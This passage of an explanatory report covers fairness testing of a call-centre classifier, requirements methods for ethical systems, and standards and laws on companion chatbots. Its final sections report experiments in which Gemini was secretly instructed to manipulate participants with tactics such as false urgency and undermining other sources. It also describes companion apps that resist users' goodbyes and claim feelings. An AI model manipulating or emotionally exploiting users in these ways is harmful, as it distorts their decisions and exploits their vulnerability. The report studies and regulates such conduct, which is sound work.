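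Sutcliffe also says that women's calls can be longer because women tend to be more patient and thorough, and that older operators respond more slowly because of normal ageing. He cites no evidence for either claim, so the company should check them in its own records. If longer calls solve more problems the first time, so that fewer customers ring back, the classifier is penalising good work. The records can also show how much slower older operators are. If the delay is a few seconds and customers don't mind it, the company has to decide whether it is a good reason to call someone an underperformer, because the records can't settle that.

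A dependency model contains only the influences that somebody thinks of. Sutcliffe learned of these influences from data scientists and machine learning experts, and he suggests collecting them as reusable patterns for other projects. Operators should contribute too, since they know which shifts and customers worsen their averages.

### Measuring the gap between younger and older staff

Suppose the classifier flags 20 of 200 younger operators (10 percent) and 36 of 200 older ones (18 percent) as underperforming. A two-proportion test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. Overall, the classifier flags 56 of 400 operators, or 14 percent, so the gap in standard errors is

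z = (0.18 − 0.10) / √(0.14 × 0.86 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.3

If age made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 2 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.02). This is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so by this test the company has a problem.

The classifier does pass another common test, the four-fifths rule, which American government agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion. The rule compares the rates at which groups get the good outcome, and treats a rate below 80 percent of the highest group's as evidence of discrimination. The agencies wrote it for race, sex and ethnic origin, but the same calculation works for any groups. Here the good outcome is not being flagged, and the rate is 0.82 for older staff and 0.90 for younger staff. The ratio is 0.91, well above the 0.80 threshold.

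| Measure | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-proportion test | p ≈ 0.02 | Fails at the 0.05 level |
| Older staff's unflagged rate ÷ younger staff's | 0.91 | Passes a limit of 0.8 |
| Younger staff's flag rate ÷ older staff's | 0.56 | Fails a limit of 0.8 |

All three results come from the same 56 flags. The ratio of unflagged rates looks good because most people in both groups are not flagged. Even if the classifier flagged 1 percent of younger staff and 20 percent of older staff, the ratio would be 0.80/0.99, or 0.81, and the company would still pass.

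The two-proportion test has a different weakness, since its result depends on how many people the company employs. With the same flag rates but only 50 people in each group, z would be 1.2 and p about 0.25, so a small call centre would pass. A call centre with 10,000 people in each group would fail with flag rates of 14 and 15 percent. The test measures how confident the company can be that a gap exists, but not whether the gap is large enough to matter. The company should therefore also report the size of the gap. Here it is 8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 15.

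When a company chooses a measure, it decides which mistakes to tolerate. If it uses only the ratio of unflagged rates, it will rarely have to investigate, but any bias it misses will harm its older staff. It will spend money on false alarms if it reacts to every small gap. The right balance depends on what happens to flagged operators. A modest gap may be acceptable if they get extra training, but if they can lose their jobs, it matters a great deal that the classifier is 1.8 times as likely to flag older staff.

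Equal flag rates are also only one idea of fairness. Suppose supervisors listened carefully to everyone's calls and found that the operators who needed help were exactly the 20 younger and 36 older ones the classifier had flagged. The classifier would have made no mistakes, but its flag rates would be unequal. To flag 28 people in each group, it would have to flag eight younger operators who were doing well and ignore eight older ones who needed help. Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, point out that notions of fairness can be incompatible in this way. The company and its staff should choose a measure before they see the results, or the company will be tempted to choose one that the classifier passes.

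### Testing whether shifts explain the gap

Under the dependency model, older staff may get more flags because they work busier shifts. To test this, the company can compare older and younger operators on the same shift. Suppose 125 of the 200 older operators work the peak shift, but only 25 of the 200 younger ones do. The table shows two patterns, either of which would produce the original totals of 20 and 36 flags.

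| | Younger staff flagged | Older staff flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern A, peak shift | 6 of 25 (24%) | 30 of 125 (24%) |
| Pattern A, quiet shift | 14 of 175 (8%) | 6 of 75 (8%) |
| Pattern B, peak shift | 3 of 25 (12%) | 24 of 125 (19%) |
| Pattern B, quiet shift | 17 of 175 (10%) | 12 of 75 (16%) |

In pattern A, the gap disappears when the company compares people on the same shift, so shifts explain all of it. In pattern B, the classifier flags older staff more often on both shifts, and shifts explain only a little of the gap.

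The Mantel-Haenszel test combines the shifts into one result. It compares the number of older operators flagged with the number expected if age made no difference within a shift. In pattern B, older staff make up 125 of the 150 people on the peak shift, which has 27 flags, so they would be expected to get 22.5 of them. The same calculation for the quiet shift gives 8.7. The expected total is therefore about 31, but older staff get 36 flags. The test gives p ≈ 0.10, which is not significant, even though a gap of 6 or 7 points remains on each shift. The peak shift has too few younger people to tell whether age makes a difference, so this result does not show that the gap went away after adjusting for shifts.

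If there are more influences, such as products and types of customer, the company could use regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. The company should not adjust for anything that age bias might have caused, such as earlier warnings from a supervisor, because that would hide the bias. An experiment would be more convincing than either method. The company could move some randomly chosen volunteers to the other shift for a few months and see whether their flags changed.

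Even in pattern A, the classifier treats older operators unfairly, because it flags them for working when the phones are busiest. The company would need to compare operators only with others on the same shift. It might also ask why so many of its older staff work the peak shift.

### Monitoring the requirements

The company should repeat these checks because shifts, products and staff change. It should write them as awareness requirements, each with a limit and a response. *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems* (Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues, 2011) introduced the idea with the example of ambulance dispatch software. Searches of the software's call database should succeed 95 percent of the time each week. If they don't, the system can mark calls as possibly ambiguous. Under a further requirement, someone has to investigate the database if the system misses the weekly target in two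 weeks out of four.

An awareness requirement can also monitor an assumption about the world, for example that the telephone network works 99 percent of the time. For the call centre, a crucial assumption is that all shifts are about equally demanding. The company might write these awareness requirements:

| What the company monitors | Limit | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag rates by age, sex and ethnicity, monthly | p below 0.05, or one group's rate more than 1.25 times another's | Advisory alert, and an analyst compares people on the same shifts and products |
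| Gap within the same shifts and products | p below 0.001, or a gap above 5 points for three months | The company stops using the flags until it has found the cause |
| Assumption that shifts are equally demanding | Average call length differs by more than 10 percent | The classifier compares operators only within shifts |
| Operators' freedom to spend time on hard problems | More than 10 percent have ended calls early to protect their average | The company reviews its use of call length |
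| Advisory alerts | More than three in a year | Managers and staff representatives review the whole system |

Sutcliffe recommends separating advisory alerts from violations serious enough to halt the system. One reason is that repeated testing produces false alarms. If a company runs 12 independent monthly tests of a perfectly fair classifier, the chance that at least one gives p below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. With a limit of 0.001, the chance is about 1 percent. The real risk is lower because the same people appear every month, but testing several characteristics raises it. The gap between 10 and 18 percent would trigger the advisory alert, and the analyst would then examine the shifts.

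None of these tests works well for a group of ten operators, because even a large bias could look like chance. For small groups, a supervisor should review each flag.

Sutcliffe has requirements and software engineers build the monitors, and data analysts choose the tests and tolerance limits. Analysts can best explain how often each limit would give a false alarm or miss a real bias. But the limit also determines how much unequal treatment the staff must accept, so the analysts shouldn't set it alone. Souza and colleagues suggest starting with words such as "high success rate" and adding numbers later, which would give operators and managers something to discuss before the statistical work begins.

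### Checking rules for conflicts

The responses in the table could contradict each other or the company's existing procedures. Several methods from 2026 turn values into written rules and use software to look for conflicts. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a process based on SLEEC rules, named after the five adjectives in the title. Each rule has the form "when this happens, do that", often with a time limit and exceptions that begin with "unless".

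In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a care robot must open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. If the user is both undressed and highly distressed, the rules must settle which exception applies. Treating "unless" as a plain logical "or" leads to inconsistencies when there are several exceptions, so the rules need a fixed order. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives priority to the last exception, so the robot would open the curtains.

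Conflicts between rules are harder to spot. In Calinescu and colleagues' main example, a home-care robot must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another rule forbids the robot to call for four minutes if a user has fallen but does not agree to a call. If the alarm sounds one minute after the fall, the robot must call by the third minute but may not call until the fourth. The software finds the conflict, and the team can shorten the ban to one minute.

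Software can also find rules that prevent something the system must do. An unconscious person cannot agree to a call, so under the original rules the robot would never call for help if a user fell and lost consciousness. The revised rule bans calling without consent only if the user is responsive, so the robot needs a way to check responsiveness.

The call centre's rules could conflict in the same way. Suppose one rule requires the company to tell a supervisor about a flagged operator within a day, and another stops all flags for a week after a fairness alert. If the classifier flags someone during that week, the company can't follow both rules. It could add an exception that sends the flag to an independent reviewer, so that an operator who is struggling still gets help.

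SLEEC rules govern how a system responds to particular situations, not its overall objectives. For example, a rule can stop the flags when the gap exceeds 5 points, but the software can't determine whether 5 is the right threshold. Non-specialists can read the rules fairly easily, but *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports that they have trouble interpreting the conflict checker's output. The paper's tool uses a language model to help explain the conflicts.

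Once a value has become a rule, people may forget why the rule exists. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) therefore start with goals that record the value, its source and a practical stand-in, such as consent for autonomy. Software then translates the goals into SLEEC rules. They tried this on a network of medical sensors that a patient wears. The checker found a conflict when the patient withdrew consent to full monitoring while the system was tracking them outdoors, because stopping would break the goal of monitoring their vital signs. Because the goals record the values behind the rules, a patient or doctor can see that autonomy conflicts with safety, which is more useful to them than seeing that two lines of code are incompatible.

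*HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) presents a method for finding conflicts between people's values before anyone writes detailed rules. Engineers write requirements for monitoring people in a restricted form of English that names everyone affected. Each of those people, or a representative, then chooses one of Schwartz's 56 detailed values and explains the choice. Schwartz placed compatible values close together on a map, and HM-Req uses the distance between two values as a conflict score from 0 to 1. In an example about tracking factory workers by satellite, a worker chooses freedom and a manager chooses authority, which gives a score of 0.55, in the top quarter of possible scores.

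This score depends only on the two values, so an operator and a manager who chose freedom and authority would also get 0.55, whether the company planned to record call lengths or film the toilets. HM-Req gives two people who choose the same value a score of 0, even if they disagree about what it means. For example, an older operator who wants equal flag rates and a younger one who wants equal error rates might both choose equality. Pfister and colleagues call the score a naive baseline for deciding what to discuss first, and warn that a low score does not prove agreement. The written explanations are probably more useful than the score.

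### Evidence that the methods help

Most of the evidence is case studies and demonstrations. All four analysts who tried Thew and Sutcliffe's method named changes they had made because of it, including new interview questions and controls on access to data. But they had volunteered, three found the full method time-consuming, and one thought he probably wouldn't use it again because it wasn't part of his company's standard process. No comparison group did the same work without the method, so the analysts might have made some of the changes anyway.

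Research on emotional goals has similar limits. *Eliciting and modeling emotional requirements* reviews 46 studies and notes that many came from overlapping groups of researchers, so they provide less independent support than 46 unrelated studies would. The studies also define emotion differently, which makes their results hard to combine.

Studies of the newer methods have mostly shown that they can work technically. Souza and colleagues' monitor gave correct verdicts in staged ambulance scenarios, and the SLEEC checkers found real contradictions in small sets of rules. HM-Req's restricted English could fully express 98 of 129 test requirements and partly express another 28. Sixteen of 17 people surveyed thought its conflict display would be useful, but eight of the 17 were researchers, and the group was judging a prototype rather than using it on a project. Several of them also made mistakes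 when writing requirements in the restricted English.

None of these studies measured whether the finished system treated people better. Thew and Sutcliffe considered a controlled experiment impractical in real companies, but a smaller one seems feasible. Researchers could give several teams the same call-centre records, with a shift effect and an age bias planted in them, ask half the teams to use these methods, and count how many of the biases each team found and how long it took. This would show whether the methods help people find problems they would otherwise miss, though not what happens in a company with deadlines and office politics.

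The statistical checks need less support of this kind because anyone with the company's records can repeat them. The main uncertainty is whether hunch lists, emotional goals and dependency diagrams make a team more likely to run the right checks, since an experienced manager might think to check shift patterns without any of them.

### Whether values are too contested to specify

Some critics doubt that values can become requirements. Herrmann and colleagues point out that people interpret the same value differently, that values conflict and change over time, and that trust in a bank differs from trust in a self-driving car. Some ethnographers go further and argue that we can understand values only within a particular culture, which would make any general list of values misleading.

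Thew and Sutcliffe reply that a list is only a starting point for interviews. That seems a good answer to the ethnographers, because the analyst still has to find out what trust means in this call centre. But this answer doesn't help much when people understand each other and still disagree, as they may over equal flag rates.

However, the company can't avoid the disagreement by leaving fairness out of its requirements. The classifier will flag some share of older staff either way, and if nobody sets a limit, the company has accepted whatever gap the training data produces. A requirement such as "no group's flag rate may exceed 1.25 times another's" lets an operator see what the company decided and argue for a different number, though it doesn't settle what fairness is.

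A precise number can also make a poor decision look objective. A company whose classifier passes the four-fifths rule may announce that the classifier is fair, and staff may not know that another measure gave the opposite result. The written requirement should therefore name the measures the company rejected and explain why it rejected them.

The more difficult problem is that managers have power over operators, who may not speak freely in a workshop with them if they fear for their jobs. Thew and Sutcliffe's method relies on negotiation to resolve conflicts. Herrmann and colleagues criticise an older method for adding up people's answers without considering who has power over whom. They propose that systems should record values explicitly, support negotiation over trade-offs and let people revise the results after launch, but they have not yet tried this on a real system. At the call centre,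 a union or an elected representative could negotiate the limits for the operators and have the right to see the monthly results.

If the parties still can't agree, Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling the project as a valid outcome. The call centre could instead cancel only the rating of individual operators and use the same records to find overloaded shifts and products that confuse customers.

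## Standards and laws on simulated empathy and manipulation

Unlike call-centre staff, who can elect someone to negotiate for them, people who use companion apps have no union, so their protection depends on standards bodies and legislators. So far, the most detailed rules on simulated empathy are voluntary, and the binding ones cover much less.

### The IEEE's two standards

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets technical standards, published IEEE 7014, *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, in 2024. It covers systems that can identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states. It therefore applies to both a companion app and Budapest Bank's call analysis.

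Volunteers spent five years writing the standard. The working group had 28 voting members at the end of 2020, according to Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021). The members disagreed about whether ethical questions have universal answers or ones that depend on the setting. They could not reconcile these views, so they decided not to prescribe a single code of ethics.

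Instead, developers who follow 7014 have to explain their choices. Ben Bland, who chaired the group, describes the approach in *Artificial Empathy with Ben Bland*, an interview on the podcast Pondering AI. Throughout a system's life, whoever controls it has to state what it is for, what it can probably do, why they chose this technology and why it suits these users. They also have to consider whether to release it to everyone or only a restricted group. If harm follows, others can compare it with those statements and judge whether the developer should have foreseen it. Under 7014, Budapest Bank would have had to explain why it expected its software to recognise anger.

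Bland is wary of lists of forbidden uses because every definition creates a loophole. For example, the EU bans inferring employees' emotions, but a program could get round the ban by telling a manager only that an employee's pitch had risen and her words had become more negative. The manager would then conclude that she was angry. Requiring explanations can also fail, because a company can give a fluent explanation of a harmful choice. The working group worried in 2021 that guidance too open to interpretation would "lack teeth" or help companies look ethical without changing anything.

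IEEE (2026) approved an extension, 7014.1, in February 2026 and published it in June. It covers general-purpose AI that companies market as a companion, assistant, co-pilot or partner. Bakir and McStay (2024) point out in *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* that the original standard deals mainly with biometric systems, such as software that labels facial expressions. A chatbot can seem empathetic through its choice of words alone. According to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, around 70 people worked on 7014.1. Andrew McStay, a professor at Bangor University, chaired the group.

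They distinguish weak empathy, which means reading someone's state and responding to it, from strong empathy, which adds shared feeling and a sense of responsibility for the other person. In an interview with IEEE, McStay gives the example of someone lost in a building just before a meeting. A passer-by who knows that feeling of mild panic may feel compelled to help. An AI system might also usefully get the person to the meeting, but it has only weak empathy. "Emulated empathy" describes technology that appears to have strong empathy. McStay thinks the main harm occurs when users confuse the two.

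The 29 recommendations in 7014.1 deal with matters such as sycophancy, nudging, emotional dependency, sexual interaction and "ghostbots" that imitate the dead. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, lists some of the practical measures:

- explain weak empathy to users when they start using the product
- repeat the explanation during long sessions
- mark replies that simulate support
- detect early signs of dependency
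- steer distressed users towards human help

This is more specific than most ethical guidance, but a developer still has to decide what counts as a long session or a sign of dependency, and how many dependent users the app may fail to detect.

Bakir and McStay think it is acceptable for an AI partner to deceive in some circumstances, as long as it does not betray the user's trust or the duty to act in the user's interest. A companion app that claims to be glad about a user's exam result may do no harm, but McStay says AI should never pretend to care in order to extract personal data.

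No company has to adopt either document. IEEE standards state requirements with "shall", while recommended practices such as 7014.1 use "should", so even a company that adopts 7014.1 is following advice. McStay concedes that a standard "counts for little" until regulators refer to it in codes of practice, purchasing rules or guidance. Emotional AI Lab also suggests that courts could cite it as evidence of what counts as reasonable design, which would give it some force without a new law.

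### The EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the AI Act restricts emotion recognition at work. It also bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans took effect in February 2025, but they apply only to systems that also meet two tests.

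The first is material distortion, meaning that the system must have the aim or effect of substantially changing people's behaviour. For manipulative techniques, the Act also requires that the system appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Because an effect is enough, a company could break the law with a model that learned from users' reactions to manipulate them, although its lawyers might dispute whether the technique was "purposefully" manipulative.

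The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission's guidelines call for a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm.

The "one more thing" reply that De Freitas and colleagues tested would probably meet the first test, because the extra 82 seconds suggest that it changed people's decisions. It would probably not meet the second, because a delay of 82 seconds is not a significant harm. The Act's preamble includes harms that accumulate over time, but the same delay every evening would add up to about eight hours a year, which still seems too little to count as significant harm unless the user loses sleep or neglects friends.

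Loneliness is also missing from the list of protected vulnerabilities. The guidelines define vulnerability broadly enough to include emotional susceptibility, but DLA Piper (2025) points out that this susceptibility must result from age, disability or socio-economic situation. A lonely 35-year-old with a good job therefore probably would not qualify, though a lonely pensioner might. The ban on manipulative techniques protects both, but only if someone can show that the app used one.

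The guidelines include examples close to companion apps. One is a system that keeps young users dependent on it through addictive rewards. Another, which Wiggin mentions, is a chatbot that supposedly supports people's mental health but exploits their vulnerability. The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (European Commission, 2025) describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

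Since August 2025, a breach of Article 5 of the EU AI Act can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and the Future of Privacy Forum calls the system "highly fragmented". Privacy regulators have also acted against companion apps. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million under the GDPR, partly for inadequate age checks.

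### Companion chatbot laws in California and China

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to adopt specific safeguards, without anyone having to prove manipulation. Operators must tell users that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a published procedure for handling suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from showing these users sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report annually how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

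An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that clause. SB 243 therefore has no specific rule against a chatbot that pleads with an adult to stay.

In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures for services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. Providers would have to offer an easy way to exit and stop when the user asked to leave. They could not design services with the goal of replacing users' social contact or making them addicted, and they would have to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use. They would also have to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and have a person take over the conversation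 if a user threatened suicide. Emotional AI Lab now lists China among the places with rules on anthropomorphism.

Some of these duties are easy to check, such as showing a reminder after two or three hours. Verifying that addiction is not a design goal is much harder, because a company that rewards its model for long conversations may never have written down addiction as a goal.

Legislators also struggle to define which products to cover. In June 2026 the British government announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s, along with limits on "similar intimate functionalities" in other chatbots. McStay and Vian Bakir had surveyed 1,009 British teenagers who used AI companions. Of these, 78 percent used ChatGPT, the most common choice, and only around 5 percent gave romance or sex as a reason. A law restricted to apps sold as romantic partners would miss most of this use. SB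 243 partly avoids the problem because it defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including meeting a user's social needs.

### Whether the EU's harm threshold is too high

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that existing law does not deal well with the harms these products may cause, such as reduced autonomy and poorer relationships with other people. These harms tend to develop slowly and are hard to trace to any one reply. In *KI-Chatbots*, a report by the German newsroom Correctiv, Nicolaus (2026) concludes that European legislation so far offers little protection against manipulation by chatbots.

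The evidence a regulator would need is also scarce. Even Fang and colleagues' trial could not establish whether heavy use of ChatGPT made people lonelier or lonely people used it more. To act on accumulated loneliness, an authority might need better evidence about one app than researchers have about chatbots in general. The words "reasonably likely" mean the authority does not have to wait for the harm to happen, but it still needs grounds for predicting it.

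Defenders of the threshold reply that ordinary persuasion works on people's feelings too. A charity may show a hungry child, and a stop-smoking app may frighten users with pictures of diseased lungs, but few people would want to ban either. The guidelines therefore require distortion beyond lawful persuasion, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. If companies risked 7 percent of their turnover for any emotional appeal, they would probably drop the helpful ones too.

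Milder manipulation may be illegal under other laws. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans unfair practices that distort consumers' decisions, whether or not they cause significant harm. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. A consumer authority could therefore argue that the "one more thing" reply is unfair, even if it is too minor for the AI Act to ban.

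This seems a good reason to keep a high threshold for the AI Act's largest fines, provided that consumer law works. The Commission doubts that it does. After a 2024 review found gaps in online protection, it began planning a Digital Fairness Act covering issues such as dark patterns (designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make) and addictive design. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies have no new duties under it yet.

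Legislators could also ban specific conduct without a harm test. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes one such ban. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned systems that create realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban depends on consent, so nobody has to prove significant harm. This works because the conduct is easy to define. Refusing to let a user leave is nearly as easy to define, and China's draft dealt with it in much the same way.

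### Whether it helps to say "this is an AI"

Article 50 of the AI Act requires notice of emotion recognition and also requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the new transparency rules on 2 August 2026. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that disclosure is a separate duty from the ban on deceptive techniques, so a clearly labelled chatbot can still break the ban.

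Disclosure changes how people experience a conversation. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that messages written by AI made people feel more "heard" than messages written by other people, but that people felt less heard when told the message came from an AI. Someone deciding whether to rely on a companion would reasonably want to know that its messages come from an AI. In McStay and Bakir's survey, nearly a quarter of the teenagers believed that AI can feel, which suggests that some users need this information.

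The evidence that disclosure protects people from influence is much weaker. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy and found that labelling the arguments as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. Cheng and colleagues found the same for flattering advice, and in Glickman and Sharot's experiment people deferred more to answers they believed came from an AI. Most users already know the information on the label. In McStay and Bakir's survey, 77 percent knew that AI cannot feel, yet just over half had confided something serious to an AI.

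A label also doesn't restrict what the chatbot claims later in the conversation. Nicolaus reports on tests by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, published in November 2026. ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI told a 13-year-old that what she had written made them sad. Meta AI claimed to remember a lovely moment in the kitchen, when the user had soup and it had been thinking about salad and dessert. A user may know that she is talking to a program and still respond when it says it is sad.

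The explanation of weak empathy in 7014.1 addresses this more directly. McStay compares it to a New York law that requires companion apps to remind users repeatedly that they are talking to a program that cannot feel human emotion. Researchers could test whether such reminders limit dependence better than a plain AI label by assigning users to one or the other and measuring their dependence after several weeks. A developer could also train the chatbot not to claim feelings, so that it doesn't contradict its label.

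### Rewriting a legal duty as a requirement

Suppose a law said that a companion app must not exploit a user's loneliness to prolong use. Most people would understand this, but a tester could not check it. The developer might rewrite it like this:

| Part of the requirement | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Condition | A user has told the app in the past 30 days that they feel lonely, and now says that they want to stop |
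| Measure | The share of these occasions on which the app's reply, or a notification in the next 24 hours, gives the user a new reason to continue |
| Threshold | Below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence |

The threshold determines how many conversations the developer needs to test. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 percent, this chance falls below 5 percent at 299 tests, so the developer needs at least 299 conversations without a failure. Flourish's 200 goodbyes without a failure would not be enough, because that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5 percent.

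Someone also has to judge what counts as a new reason to continue. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests one way to make such judgements. A language model evaluates a whole dialogue five times, and a threshold sets how many evaluations must agree before the dialogue counts as parasocial, meaning it encourages a one-sided emotional bond. On 30 dialogues written by Claude, requiring all five to agree gave a perfect score, while looser thresholds tended to result in confusion between parasocial dialogue and sycophancy.

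Thirty artificial dialogues are a small test, and requiring all five evaluations to agree could work badly on harder cases. Suppose each evaluation catches 90 percent of bad replies, wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones, and makes errors independently of the others. All five would then agree on only 59 percent of the bad replies (0.9⁵). Requiring just one flag would catch nearly all the bad replies but also flag 41 percent of the harmless ones (1 − 0.9⁵). Repeated evaluations by the same model usually share some mistakes, so the real figures would differ, but the developer would still have to choose between missing more violations and raising more false alarms.

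The rewritten requirement protects fewer people than the duty does, because it leaves out lonely users who never mention their loneliness. To include them, the app would have to infer loneliness from their behaviour, and a company would need the same ability to exploit it. China accepted that risk when its draft required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence.

The measure also leaves out the word "exploit", and with it the question of whose interest the app is serving. If a user says goodbye in a way that suggests suicide, the app should try to keep the conversation going while it finds help, but the measure would count that as a failure. The developer can add an exception for emergencies, but other exceptions will be harder to foresee. A judge applying the original duty could consider them as they arose.

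A companion could also prolong use without resisting a goodbye. If it is always available and patient, and slightly more attentive than the user's friends, a lonely person may not want to stop, and the app would still pass the test. Whether this is exploitation or just a good product is a matter of judgement under the duty, and the requirement doesn't cover it. A limit on hours of use would catch some of these cases, but it would also cut off housebound people who benefit from the company.

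If lonely users say goodbye a million times a day, an app just under the 1 percent threshold could still pressure them nearly 10,000 of those times, whereas the duty permits none. The developer needs some threshold because no finite test can prove a rate of zero, but the threshold reflects only what the test can show and does not make the remaining cases acceptable.

The company should therefore keep the original duty next to the requirement. It should block any release that fails the test. When users or staff find a tactic that breaches the duty but that the test did not cover, the company should stop it and add it to the test, even if the release passed.

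## Testing whether a chatbot reads, exploits or manipulates its users

A tester can check how an app responds to a goodbye because she knows which reply to look at. Manipulation is usually harder to locate. A chatbot might steer someone towards a bad investment over ten polite messages, none of which looks wrong by itself. Testers can count the manipulative tactics in the chatbot's messages, or measure what people believe and do after talking to it. Google DeepMind did both in 2026, and the two measures did not always match.

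### Google DeepMind's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy (such as police use of facial recognition), a choice between a safe and a risky fictional investment fund, or a choice between two fictional food supplements.

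Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them, chosen at random, then read cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. For half of these people, Gemini was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. For the other half, the instruction named no tactics and prohibited deception. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could back it with money, for example by investing their bonus in the fund they had chosen.

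An AI grader searched Gemini's messages about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, social pressure and casting doubt on other sources. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of messages when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when Gemini was given only the goal. The next table shows the share of people initially against Gemini's side who ended up on it, calculated from the published counts.

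| Subject | Cards | Gemini with a goal only | Gemini told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, Gemini used the tactics more than three times as often when told to manipulate, but changed barely more minds. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not consistently predict how much it influences people. People changed their views less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more when Gemini maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective.

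The tactics may still work. The 3-point difference on public policy has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −3 to +9 points, so they could have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. The version told to manipulate also did at least as well as the other on all 12 measures of opinion and behaviour, and its advantage in changing minds about supplements was statistically significant. More manipulation probably does influence people somewhat more, but the number of tactics used is a poor predictor of how much.

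The comparison with the cards is even weaker evidence of manipulation, because a chatbot can also change someone's mind with good arguments. Effects on behaviour were smaller than effects on opinion. Of the people who read the cards, 52 percent invested their bonus, compared with 60 and 62 percent in two groups that talked to Gemini. Results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a company can't assume that a test result from one country holds elsewhere.

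Google DeepMind's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), presents the findings as evidence about potential misuse. This is fair, since Gemini always had a hidden goal in the experiments. They don't show how often it manipulates people who simply ask it for advice.

### Four criteria for manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four criteria that a definition of manipulation might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each is difficult to apply to a trained system, such as a heater shop's sales program that is rewarded for selling protection plans.

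A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. One way to check for this is to draw a diagram of causes. If arrows lead from a chatbot's message to a customer's anxiety, then to a purchase and then to a reward, the chatbot has an incentive to make her anxious. But it may never have learned that strategy in training. A model can also manipulate people without this incentive, because it learned to imitate manipulative characters in novels.

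Carroll and colleagues define a system as having intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some goal, which does not require consciousness. Researchers have not agreed how to measure intent in a neural network. One proposal is to change the effect of an action and see whether the system adapts. For example, a test could stop false urgency from producing sales and check whether the program switches to another kind of pressure. A definition of manipulation that left out intent would also count a single random lapse.

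Influence is covert when the customer doesn't know how the program is trying to influence her. She may know that it works for the shop but not that it is rewarded for selling protection plans, and it is unclear how much she has to know before the influence stops being covert. Asking her is unreliable, because the question can lead her to think that something happened.

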